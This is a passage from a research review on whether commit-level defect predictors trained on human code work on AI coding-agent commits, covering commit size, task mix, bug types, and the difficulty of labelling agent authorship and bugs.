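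Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, made the broadest comparison. They searched 128,018 GitHub projects for the traces that agents leave, such as configuration files, co-author trailers, branch names and pull-request labels. They checked 399 of the flagged commits by hand and found that 8 had clearly been flagged by mistake. They compared commit sizes from January 2025 to February 2026 in projects that had both agent configuration files and visible agent commits.

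The median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, and the median human commit added 11. At the third quartile, the figures were 114 and 41. The earlier comparison of 41 OpenHands commits with human ones also found that the agent's commits added more lines. Deletions differed much less (medians of 7 and 5). The median commit touched two files in both groups, but commits that touched more than 20 files were 30% more frequent with AI assistance.

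Two measurement problems bias this comparison in opposite directions. If a team squashes a pull request into one commit, the whole commit counts as AI-assisted even when a person wrote part of it. Agents can also work without leaving traces, and their commits then count as human. Robbes and colleagues expect that removing these hidden agent commits from the human group would widen the gap.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. The AI commits changed an average of 25 lines, against 152 for the human ones, and 93 files, against 345. They found 12,749 commits and 19,816 files by searching for source files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", removing irrelevant matches with a set of rules, and using a language model to classify the uncertain cases. They compared each AI file with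 two human-written files from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length where possible.

These averages are weak evidence. The standard deviation of the human line counts is 1,834, so a few very large commits dominate the mean. In both groups the average number of files exceeds the average number of lines, which suggests that the line count covers only the sampled file. The human sample also starts from files, so a commit that imported a thousand files may have had a thousand chances to be selected. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the data, so much of the code probably came from a chat window rather than an agent.

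One of the study's questions is whether developers commit more often with AI, but the results cover only the timing of commits and don't answer it. AI commits were slightly more likely to be made outside working hours (37.2% against 35.8%) and less likely to be made in the 30 days before a release (62.2% against 69.4%).

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and found that the human ones tended to be larger. Cliff's delta was 0.54 for commits, 0.45 for files, 0.45 for deleted lines and 0.28 for added lines. Here, it is the probability that a random human pull request has a higher value than a random agent one, minus the probability that it has a lower value.

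Agent commits can be longer than human ones even when agent pull requests are shorter. For example, if a person completes a pull request in five commits of 20 lines and an agent completes one in two commits of 40 lines, the agent's commits are twice as long but its pull request is a fifth shorter. Agent inputs may therefore be larger than human ones for a predictor that scores commits, but smaller for one that scores pull requests.

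The agents also differ from each other. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared merged pull requests by five agents with human ones from the same Python repositories and periods. The table gives Cliff's delta, which here is positive when the agent's pull requests were larger. Values within about 0.15 of zero are negligible by convention.

| Agent | Commits | Files | Changed lines |
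|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Copilot | 0.17 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Cursor | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Devin | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Codex | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

An average over all agents thus depends on which product supplied most of the data. Codex opened 6,057 of the 9,428 agent pull requests in the study. Both pull-request studies also compare sizes only for merged pull requests, but a just-in-time predictor has to score rejected changes too. The estimated chance of a merge ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code.

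### When a longer commit deserves a higher score

Consider a predictor with a single feature and invented coefficients:

z = −3.5 + 0.5·ln(1 + LA)

If the typical commit grows from 20 added lines to 60, the predicted odds of a bug rise by a factor of (61/21)^0.5, or about 1.7, which takes the probability from 12% to 19%. The medians that Robbes and colleagues found, 11 and 31 lines, would give a factor of 1.6.

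This warning is correct if a 60-line agent commit is as risky as a 60-line human commit. That would be a pure covariate shift, and the predictor would correctly flag more commits.

A higher risk score is a false alarm if the extra lines are safer than those the predictor learned from. Suppose a person changes 20 lines of production code in one file, and an agent makes the same edit but also adds a 40-line test file. Lines added go from 20 to 60, files touched from one to two, and entropy from 0 to 0.92, where the maximum for two files is 1. All three features now indicate more risk, although the production code is identical and the tests might have caught a mistake. Boilerplate, such as the standard code for a web form, has a similar effect.

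People also commit tests and boilerplate, so a coefficient learned from human commits already averages over them. This material causes false alarms only because agents add more of it than people did. Counting production lines and test lines separately should remove much of the error from tests, but boilerplate in production files is harder to separate.

There is some evidence that AI code uses more lines for similar logic. Mao and colleagues found an average of 8.2 statements per function in AI code and 5.6 in human code, a difference of 47%. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, was only 6% higher. If bugs occur mainly in branching logic, the predictor overestimates the risk of AI code, since 47% more lines would raise the predicted odds of a defect by about 21% for nearly the same number of paths.

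However, if the extra statements were harmless padding, AI code should have fewer problems per line than human code. The static analyser CodeQL reported 0.84 errors per thousand lines of AI code and 0.85 per thousand lines of human code, and slightly more alerts overall for the AI code. Static alerts are not confirmed bugs, and most of this code did not come from agents, but the result is still a reason not to dismiss long agent commits as verbosity.

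### Where one commit ends

The size of a commit also depends on when its author commits, which for an agent is partly a setting. Some agents return a whole session as one patch, while others commit after each step. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, the largest difference in commit counts was between Copilot and Codex, with Copilot's pull requests containing far more commits (Cliff's delta of 0.58).

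A team can also put rules about commits in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,541 agent commits against the instructions in such files. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never, so a written rule doesn't guarantee uniform commits.

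Suppose an agent writes 600 lines for one task. The one-feature predictor gives the work a score of 43% if it is a single commit, but if the work is split into ten commits of 60 lines, each scores 19%. A team that reviews every commit that scores above 30% would review the single commit and none of the ten, although the code is the same.

Taken together, however, the ten scores imply more risk than the single commit's score of 43%. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten commits has a bug would be 88%. To match the 43%, each of the ten would have to score about 5%. The predictor cannot make this adjustment because it learned the risk of a 60-line commit from human commits, many of which were complete pieces of work rather than a tenth of one.

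Splitting a change into small commits also affects other features. Each commit may touch fewer files and have lower entropy. If ten commits all modify the same file, then by the last one the file has nine more prior changes and an age of a few minutes.

Squashing causes the opposite problem, since one commit may mix a feature, a bug fix and a refactoring. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) cite earlier work in which such tangled changes increased the error of defect prediction by 5% to 200%. Their *AtomicCommitBench* also tests whether agents can divide a finished patch into sensible commits. They took 800 sequences of consecutive commits from ten Python projects, squashed each sequence into one diff, and asked four combinations of model and agent software to regroup the edits. Agreement with the developers' grouping, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, ranged from 0.29 for Kimi K2.5 in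 Claude Code to 0.46 for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

Developers can reasonably split the same change into commits in different ways, so low agreement isn't necessarily a failure. But it means the same diff can produce different commits, and therefore different risk scores, depending on which agent splits it. Scoring whole pull requests avoids much of this problem if the predictor is also trained on pull requests, though a pull request's size still depends on how large a task someone gave the agent.

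### Age and earlier changes of the files

A file's age and its number of earlier changes describe the code that a commit changes, so they depend less on the commit's author, but they do depend on the kind of project. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a large proportion of the new projects in its sample were built almost entirely by agents. Every file in such a project is young and has a short history. A predictor trained on mature projects may treat the files' low age as a sign of unstable code, when it shows only that the project is new.

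Agents may also change code again sooner, which would lower the age of files and raise their change counts. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) tracked functions and classes introduced by 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones. Developers or agents later removed 7.3% of the agent-written functions and classes, after a median of 3 days, and 4.1% of the human-written ones, after a median of 34 days.

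Mao and colleagues found a similar tendency, but at much lower rates. Within 90 days, 2.0% of their AI samples had further edits, compared with 0.3% of the human samples. There was no reliable difference at seven days, and reverts were close to zero in both groups. Such low rates suggest that many of the sampled repositories were fairly inactive, so the sevenfold ratio is based on a small number of files.

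Studies disagree about how stable agent code is. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that its conclusion agrees with an earlier study in which no agent's code churned more than human code. It suggests that the conflicting results may come partly from differences in the unit measured, the time window and the definition of a later change, though it did not test this.

In the same paper, a file's size and recent history predicted later modification better than the content of the agent's code did. The paper recommends that warnings at merge time give the file's history priority over its content or author. People also modify code to extend it, so modification doesn't always indicate a bug. Still, this result is a reason to expect history features to remain predictive on agent-written code better than experience features do.

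### Bug fixes and the choice of tasks

The remaining standard feature is FIX, the bug-fix flag. Robbes and colleagues classified 790 Claude Code commits by purpose and compared them with an earlier study of 88,704 human commits.

| Purpose | Claude Code | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 35.7% | 17% |
| Bug fix | 29.9% | 27% |
| Chore, such as updating dependencies | 7.1% | 31% |

The other categories, such as documentation and tests, differed by two percentage points or less. Although the share of fixes is almost the same, FIX may transfer less well than this suggests, because it is zero for both new features and chores. Among commits that were not fixes, 23% of human commits were features and 42% were chores, compared with 51% and 10% for Claude Code.

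A different mix of tasks can change the risk of a bug even if agents do every kind of task as well as people. Suppose that, among commits with identical values for all the predictor's inputs, new features introduce a bug 30% of the time and chores 10% of the time, whoever writes them. If half the human commits are features and half are chores, the predictor learns a risk of 20%. If 90% of the agent commits are features and the rest are chores, their true risk is 28%. This is concept shift by the definition used so far, but it comes only from the difference in tasks. Adding the type of task to the predictor's inputs would correct it.

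The mix of commit types also affects the size comparisons. If new features took 60 lines and chores took 10 for every author, a group with 80% features and 20% chores would average 50 lines per commit, while a group with 20% features and 80% chores would average 20. Robbes and colleagues think the larger share of features probably contributes to the length of AI-assisted commits. They also point out that adoption is highest in young projects, where feature work may take priority, and that older bots such as Dependabot already handle many chores. The groups in the table also differ because the human commits came from other projects.

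Comparing agent and human commits within the same repository helps with differences between projects, but the comparison can still be biased because developers choose which tasks to delegate. They may give agents the routine work and keep the difficult parts, or delegate large features they have no time to write. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown and probably varies between teams.

Researchers can partly control for the purpose of a commit. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) automatically labelled the purpose of 33,596 agent pull requests, and Ogenrwot and Businge suggest that models of defect risk may need to include both the task and the identity of the agent. Such labels are coarse, since two new features can differ greatly in difficulty. A cleaner test would randomly assign the same tasks to agents and people.

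For a team that runs a predictor today, the mix of tasks is part of the shift, whatever caused it. The mix matters more when the team wants to keep using a correction in the future. If developers start giving their agent dependency upgrades next month, its commits could become shorter and safer without any change in the agent, and a correction fitted to last month's commits would overstate their risk.

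## Whether agents make the bugs the predictor has learned to find

Agents may make different mistakes than people do, which would be one source of concept shift. A defect predictor usually learns one overall relation between features and bugs rather than modeling each kind of bug separately. That relation reflects the mistakes people made most often in the training data.

Suppose a project has two kinds of bugs. In the first, an author changes a function but misses code that depends on it, which happens more often when a change spans many files. In the second, an author uses a name that does not exist, which can happen in a commit of any size. The figures below are invented, and the last column adds the two risks.

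| Author | Files touched | Missed place | Nonexistent name | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Person | 6 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| Agent | 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Agent | 6 | 5% | 10% | 15% |

A predictor trained on the human commits scores the agent's one-file commit at 1% and its six-file commit at 21%. The first score is too low by a factor of ten, and the second is too high. Adjusting for the overall bug rate cannot fix both errors, and both can occur even if agents and people introduce bugs equally often. The six-file commit still ranks above the one-file commit, but the true difference in risk is 5 percentage points instead of 20, so the ranking is much less useful to a reviewer.

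A predictor can still work when agents and humans make different kinds of bugs. If references to nonexistent names also became more common as commits grew, the predictor would rank agent commits fairly well even if it had never seen that kind of bug. Its accuracy depends on which changes precede each kind of bug, but most studies of AI code report only the kinds of bugs.

### Bugs in generated functions

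In an early catalogue, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) examined 333 attempts by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex to write Python functions from real projects. All of the attempts had failed their tests, and the researchers sorted the bugs into ten patterns. Some are familiar from human code, such as missing corner cases and wrong input types. Others seem more specific to language models, such as references to objects that don't exist and steps that nobody asked for. For example, Codex was asked to return the command-line flags that a program accepts, but it sorted them first, which made the result wrong.

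Tambon and colleagues think a human developer would rarely do this, but their sample had no human bugs for comparison. All three models are also long out of date. Several of the bug patterns, such as syntax errors and unfinished functions, should be rare in the work of an agent that runs its code before committing it.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares human-written functions from public GitHub projects, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java, with versions by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model worked from the original function's description. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder also received its signature, which fixes the function's name and parameters.

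The researchers then ran static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without executing it. They used Pylint for Python and PMD for Java, and left out rules about style and documentation. The last column of the table is total warnings divided by the number of functions and by their average length, so it is approximate.

| Language | Author | Functions with a warning | Warnings per 1,000 lines |
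|---|---|---|---|
| Python | People | 55% | 118 |
| Python | ChatGPT | 39% | 94 |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 217 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 451 |
| Java | People | 34% | 68 |
| Java | ChatGPT | 35% | 86 |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 70% | 163 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 27% | 90 |

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the models did slightly better than people in Python and much worse in Java. That is true of the three models' average, but DeepSeek-Coder alone accounts for the Java result. In Java, ChatGPT was about level with people, and Qwen2.5-Coder's code had warnings in fewer functions than human code. The per-line rates are more relevant to a predictor that already uses size as a feature, because the AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Per line, all three models did worse than people in Java, and only ChatGPT did better in Python.

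The researchers compared kinds of defects across languages by assigning each rule to a category in Orthogonal Defect Classification, a standard scheme for sorting bugs. In Python, most warnings in human code concerned interfaces between parts of a program, while ChatGPT's largest category was assignment, which includes unused arguments and variables. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder also had many warnings about assignment and about the structure of functions and classes. In Java, human code had the most warnings about algorithms, including overly complex functions and objects created inside loops. The models more often left in debugging output and unused parameters.

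At least three of these differences may come partly from the study's set-up. A single Pylint rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings in the human-written Python code. It flags code that uses a class's internal members from outside that class. The researchers analysed functions in isolation, so the rule could flag a method for properly using its own class's internal members.

The unused arguments could also be an artefact of requiring models to keep the original signature. Qwen2.5-Coder had 213,264 unused-argument warnings and DeepSeek-Coder had 111,703, but ChatGPT, which did not have to keep the signature, had only 32,992. A model that must accept five parameters without seeing the rest of the project may not use them all. An agent working in the repository could look up what they are for.

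Finally, human code may have received more complexity warnings because its functions were longer. Human Java functions averaged 13.4 lines, compared with 6 to 8 for the models. But Mao and colleagues found that in real repositories, AI functions had more statements than human ones. If isolated functions do not predict the length of AI code in repositories, they are a weak guide to its bugs.

The security results are harder to explain this way. The analyser Semgrep flagged possible command injection 2,243 times in the human Python code and between 7,318 and 13,419 times in each model's code. Command injection lets an attacker make a program run commands of their choosing. Warnings about missing checks for unusual conditions were most common in the human code, with 13,157, compared with 8,214 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 1,539 for ChatGPT and none for DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen2.5-Coder's count was closer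 to the human count than to either of the other models', so a correction fitted to one agent's mistakes may not suit another agent.

The study is good evidence that code from different authors can produce different mixes of warnings. It is much weaker evidence about agents in use today. The ChatGPT version dates from April 2023, and the other two models are also several generations old. None of the three could run its code, read the surrounding files or respond to a failed test. The study also included no commits, so its results cannot show whether the models' mistakes occur in the changes that a defect predictor would rate as risky.

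### Problems that AI-authored commits introduce and fix

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits whose Git metadata named Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran static analysers on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files changed in each commit, both before and after the change. They counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it was new and fell on a line the commit had changed.

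| Type of warning | Introduced | Commits that introduced any | Share of all AI commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 5,142 | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 27,677 | 9.1% |

Code smells, which made up 89% of the warnings, are features that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables or error handling that hides every kind of error. They do not necessarily cause failures. Correctness warnings are closest to the bugs that a defect predictor tries to find, and 82% of them concerned undefined variables or references. They were concentrated in few commits, with an average of 17.5 in each commit that had any. One missing import can produce a warning at every place that uses it, so there are far more warnings than separate mistakes.

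The commits also fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed, with about 1.5 security problems introduced for each one fixed. The counting rules probably do not explain this excess, because they were biased towards fixes. A warning that disappeared counted as fixed wherever it had been, while a new warning counted as introduced only if it was on a changed line.

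The same rules exclude an important kind of mistake. If an agent deletes a function that other code still uses, the new errors appear on lines the commit did not touch, so the study does not count them. These are the missed places from the example above, and features such as the number of files are meant to help predict them.

Two of the researchers checked random samples by hand. All 99 sampled commits that they could still inspect came from the assistant named in the metadata. Of 99 sampled warnings, 85.9% described a real problem and the rest were false alarms. The sample contained only warnings that the tools had raised, so the check did not measure how many problems the tools missed. Real problems can also include code smells that are not bugs, such as an unused variable in a program that works correctly.

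Some of the warnings did correspond to confirmed bugs. In Firecrawl, a tool for extracting data from websites, Devin added a call that passed on a variable, `cache`, that did not exist in that function. The code would fail whenever it ran, and a maintainer repaired it 42 days later. In Intel's camera library librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer added the definition after three weeks. Both cases match Liu and colleagues' suggestion that AI code may look correct on its own but not fit the code around it.

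But people also use undefined names, and the study has no human commits for comparison. Liu and colleagues left them out because some could have been unmarked AI commits. Their results therefore describe the problems in AI commits but don't show that human commits have different ones.

The assistants ranged from 0.018 correctness warnings per commit for Devin to 0.112 for Claude, but they worked on different projects and tasks. Because correctness warnings were concentrated in so few commits, a handful of commits with many warnings could also shift these averages.

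Researchers could test this more directly by computing the standard change features for each of the 302,579 commits in the published dataset and checking whether correctness warnings become more frequent as commits change more lines and files. If they do, a predictor trained on human commits has a reasonable chance of ranking such mistakes correctly. If undefined names are just as common in small commits, the predictor will miss many of them.

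### Performance bugs as a precedent

Researchers can use human commits to test whether a predictor can find a kind of bug it has rarely or never seen in training. In *Evaluating the impact of falsely detected performance bug-inducing changes in JIT models* (2021), Quach, Lamothe and colleagues did this for performance bugs, which make software slow without necessarily making its results wrong. They expected such bugs to be difficult because the fix can be far from the cause. For example, a developer may compensate for a slow component by changing a setting elsewhere.

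One study started from about 200 reports of performance bugs in Cassandra and Hadoop, two large data systems, and used SZZ to trace the repairs back to 899 commits. Two reviewers then judged whether each commit had introduced the bug. They initially disagreed on 233 of them, and after discussion rejected about 59% of the 899. SZZ had traced one bug to 16 commits, of which the reviewers confirmed only eight. It had flagged one of the others because the repair also tidied an unrelated line.

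The predictor was a random forest that used the standard features except the bug-fix flag. For performance bugs, its AUC was 0.52 in one project and 0.49 in the other, which is no better than chance. For all other bugs, it was 0.84 and 0.87. Quach and colleagues conclude that just-in-time predictors find performance bugs less well than other bugs.

The same predictor caught about 90% of the commits that introduced performance bugs, slightly more than the 86% to 87% it caught for other bugs. Its low AUC must therefore come from how it scored the clean commits in the test, so it gives little reason to expect that predictors will miss agents' mistakes.

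The other published figures suggest which clean commits those were. In the project with 244 confirmed commits, the predictor correctly flagged 223 (91% recall) and raised only about 79 false alarms (74% precision). Each project also has more than 20,000 ordinary clean commits. If the test had included them, so few false alarms would have put the AUC above 0.9. The test must therefore have contained far fewer clean commits, probably the ones that SZZ had wrongly blamed for a performance bug.

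On that reading, the AUC near 0.5 means that the predictor could not distinguish commits that SZZ had blamed correctly from those it had blamed wrongly, which is unsurprising because the training labels marked both groups as bug-inducing. When Quach and colleagues corrected those labels, the AUC rose to 0.65 and 0.79. These AUC values are not comparable with those for other bugs, which come from an easier comparison with ordinary clean commits and rely on SZZ labels that the reviewers did not check.

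In another experiment, which is more relevant to agents, Quach and colleagues varied the kinds of bugs in the training data and counted how many of the confirmed performance bugs the predictor caught.

| Bugs in the training data | Caught out of 244 in one project | Caught out of 128 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and other bugs | 210 | 110 |
| Other bugs only | 201 | 111 |
| Performance bugs only | 185 | 94 |

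A predictor trained without any performance bugs still caught 82% and 87% of them, almost as many as one trained with them. Its training data included thousands of other bugs, which were evidently more useful than a few hundred performance bugs. The test contained only commits with performance bugs, so it can't measure false alarms, and a predictor that flagged every commit would have caught them all. Even so, the result suggests that large and scattered commits tend to contain many kinds of bugs, including kinds absent from a predictor's training data.

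The comparison with agents holds only partly, because people on the same projects wrote both the performance bugs and the others. With agents, the kind of bug and the reasons a change is difficult may both differ. The study is a reason to doubt that unfamiliar bugs alone would make a predictor useless, but it cannot show that agents also tend to introduce bugs in large, scattered changes.

### Models that read the changed code

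Models that take code as input could avoid this dependence on size and spread, but only if they learn to recognise the mistakes in it. The ReDef experiments tested this by corrupting the inputs to fine-tuned language models, whose predictions barely changed.

Nam and colleagues took their labels from reverts instead of using SZZ. A revert undoes an earlier commit, and developers often explain why they made it. The researchers searched 22 large C and C++ projects for reverts of changes to single functions. They had GPT-4o classify each case three times and kept a change as defective only if all three answers attributed the revert to a defect. This reduced 6,257 candidates to 3,164. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these by hand and agreed with 92 of the labels. They counted a change as clean only if none of the next five commits to the same function mentioned a problem, such as a bug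 fix or a revert.

They then presented each change to the models in five forms and corrupted four of those forms. The table gives F1 scores for CodeBERT, the best of the models, and for the much larger Qwen2.5, averaged over ten training runs. Where there are two values, the second is the score with the corrupted input.

| Input | Corruption | CodeBERT | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the function | None | 0.373 | 0.339 |
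| New version with changed lines marked | Marks placed on random lines | 0.352, 0.353 | 0.342, 0.333 |
| Old and new versions | Versions swapped half the time | 0.352, 0.354 | 0.338, 0.339 |
| Changed lines tagged as added or deleted | Tags reversed | 0.395, 0.392 | 0.354, 0.341 |
| Added lines in one block, deleted lines in another | Blocks swapped half the time | 0.397, 0.395 | 0.350, 0.350 |

The two formats that focus on the changed lines did best, probably because they are short. Around half or more of the functions were too long for the models' smaller input limit, so part of the change was often cut off in the formats that include whole functions.

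Reversing an edit can turn a repair into a bug. If a developer adds a check that a pointer is valid before using it, the reversed edit removes that check. Bug fixes make up 64% of the clean changes in ReDef, so reversing the edits should have affected many predictions, but the largest drop in F1 was only 0.013, for Qwen2.5 with reversed tags.

However, the models had little performance to lose. About 24% of the changes are defective, so flagging every change would give an F1 of 0.38. CodeBERT's best score was barely higher, and all of Qwen2.5's scores were lower. Qwen2.5's stable F1 is therefore weak evidence about what the model had learned.

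The evidence for CodeBERT is stronger because Nam and colleagues also report the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks the changes across all cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 0.24. CodeBERT scored 0.335 whether the tags were correct or reversed, so it had learned something about which changes were defective, but the direction of the edit contributed almost nothing. When it saw only the new version of the function, with no sign of what had changed, it still scored 0.309, keeping about three quarters of its gain over a random ranking.

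Two of the corruptions are less informative than the others. Nam and colleagues marked random lines and swapped the blocks in both training and testing, so the models could have learned to ignore the marks and headings. The reversed tags and swapped versions appeared only in testing, and CodeBERT's scores hardly changed with those either.

The experiments do not identify which cues the models used or compare human and agent code, so any conclusion about agent commits is an inference. Some cues may indicate where a change occurs. For example, a model might learn that certain function or variable names belong to a bug-prone part of the project. An agent that edits this code will usually keep most of the existing names, so the cue could still work.

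Other cues may reflect an author's habits. Suppose people who comment their code are also more careful, so that 5% of commented changes have a bug, compared with 15% of uncommented ones. If an agent comments on everything it writes and 10% of its changes have a bug, a model that relies on comments will give every change a score of 5%, half the actual bug rate, and the comments will no longer help it rank the changes. If the agent instead had a habit that goes with careless work in people, the scores would be too high.

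There is some evidence that such habits differ. In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, ChatGPT's function names in Python averaged 17.6 characters, compared with 14.2 for people, and all three models used a smaller vocabulary than people. These are old models writing isolated functions, and an agent may imitate its project's style, so the difference could be much larger or smaller in current agent commits.

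A team can test whether its predictor depends on coding style before it has any bug labels. It can rename local variables and remove comments in a set of agent commits, which doesn't change what the programs do, and then compare the scores of the original and edited versions. The predictor depends on style if the scores change substantially. Unchanged scores show only that local variable names and comments don't affect the predictor. The team still needs confirmed bugs to find out whether the scores are right.

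## Labelling agent commits as buggy or clean

To test a human-trained predictor on agent commits, researchers need two labels for each commit: who wrote it, and whether it introduced a bug. Version control gives neither reliably, and the errors may differ between agents and people. If errors in the bug labels are unrelated to the predictor's scores, they shrink its measured AUC towards 0.5:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

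Suppose a predictor has a true AUC of 0.80 on both human and agent commits. If 30% of the human commits labelled buggy are really clean, and 5% of those labelled clean are really buggy, the measured AUC is about 0.70. If those shares are 50% and 10% for the agent commits, it is 0.62. The lower AUC on agent commits would look like a failure to transfer, although the predictor ranks both groups equally well.

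### Who wrote the commit

An agent usually commits through the command line, as a developer would. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents that identify themselves do so most often as co-authors and less often as authors. Researchers also look for other traces of agents. The commit counts in the table come from the census of 180 million repositories in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*.

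| Evidence | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account in the author field | OpenHands, 7,972 commits | Agents that commit under a developer's name |
| Suffix on the author's name | Aider, 25,215 commits by 355 developers | Commits without the suffix |
| Co-author trailer | Claude Code | Commits whose trailer a user or a merge removed |
| Other text in the message | "Generated by Replit", 385,668 commits | Commits whose message someone rewrote |
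| Branch name | A branch named after the agent | Work on other branches; git does not store the branch name in the commit |
| Pull-request text | Codex, which rarely marks its commits | Commits made without a pull request, and who wrote each commit within one |

Many of these traces depend on settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. The default for crediting Copilot in Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases. The number of marked commits can therefore rise or fall while agents do the same amount of work. Merging can also remove traces. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that when a team squashes or rebases a pull request, whether the co-author trailers survive depends on how the tool composes the new message.

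Matching rules can also mislabel human commits as agent commits. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author data for the strings "claude", "cursor" and "copilot", among other names, and treated all remaining commits as non-agent. A search like this also matches a person called Claude. *Agents on the Patch Path* avoids this error for bot accounts by requiring the whole name to match an entry on a list, but this misses any agent that isn't listed.

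These traces can miss most agent commits. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a repository of computer-checked mathematics in which language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them (28.4%) have an agent's account name or trailer. Early sessions ran on developers' machines and used the git credentials there. The team set up bot accounts and trailers later, so the marked commits over-represent the project's later work. Most repositories have no reliable record of which commits agents wrote. In the AIDev dataset, 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled human contained explicit agent identifiers, and there is no way to count the agent-written ones without identifiers.

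Unmarked agent commits usually count as human, which can also make the difference in bug rates look smaller than it is. If people introduce bugs in 20% of their commits and agents in 10%, a "human" group in which 30% of the commits are really by agents has a bug rate of 17%. A predictor trained on that group is also trained partly on agent commits, so transfer looks easier than it is.

Training only on commits from before agents existed would solve this, but the human commits would then be older than the agent commits. Horikawa and colleagues found that the median human commit changed 16 lines in both 2020–21 and 2023–24, and 21 lines in 2025–26. Part of that increase may come from unmarked agent commits, since the median Claude Code commit in their data changed 60 lines.

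Some commits have no single correct author label. A developer may rewrite half of an agent's patch before committing it, or a squash may combine an agent's commits with a reviewer's corrections. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had undergone further changes. They also describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletion, and there is no way to tell from the commits who was right. Researchers running a transfer test could keep known mixed commits in a separate group and check whether the result changes when they count those commits as agent-written instead of human-written.

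### Detectors of AI code and how they age

If detectors could recognise agent code from its content, researchers could recover the missing author labels. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, a short conference paper from October 2026, Djire argues that such detectors become obsolete as code generators change. Djire ran three dedicated detectors on solutions to 18 programming problems in C++, Java and Python, and asked eight general-purpose language models to judge the same programs. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven generators, for a total of 18 human and 126 AI programs.

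Two of the dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, classified almost every program as AI-generated. Djire used equal numbers of human and AI programs for each generator, so these two detectors had an accuracy of 0.50, and their F1 score for recognising human code was 0.00. The third, GPT-Zero, had F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.28. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt asked only who wrote the code, with scores of 0.75 to 0.95 depending on the generator. Its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when the prompt had it examine vocabulary and purpose first.

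These results show that detectors can fail on new data, but not that age is the reason. GPT-Sniffer failed even on code from ChatGPT, the model it was built to detect. It also made errors on the human programs, whose authors had not changed. A difference in the type of program or in the cut-off could explain both kinds of error. Measuring a half-life would require running a detector at several points in time, which Djire did not do, and all seven generators are old. There were only 18 human programs, so each one has a large effect on the scores.

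Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on real commits and followed them over time. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, used signatures to label those by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, and then removed the signatures. They trained detectors to separate agent commits from human commits of the same period and tested them on repositories absent from the training data.

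The best detector counted words in the commit message and the changed code. Its AUC was 0.859, but its precision was only 33% because just 5.9% of the test commits were marked as agents' work. Among 1,000 commits, it would flag about 88, of which 29 would be among the 59 marked as agents' work. Some of the other flagged commits may be unmarked agent commits, so the true precision could be higher. A current language model, gpt-6-sol, did no better on a smaller sample, with an AUC of 0.80 after seeing 16 examples.

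Most of the signal came from long messages and large changes. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. When the researchers compared Claude Code commits only with human commits of similar size and message length, the word-counting detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Detectors are therefore a poor source of author labels for a transfer test, even apart from their precision. A detector that picks out large commits will skew the "agent" group towards them, and size is one of the defect predictor's main inputs. The labelling would then create part of the covariate shift that the test finds.

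The detectors also transferred poorly to new agents. When the training data contained no Claude Code commits, the word-counting detector's AUC for that agent was 0.524, close to chance. A detector based on general features such as message length and change size reached 0.702.

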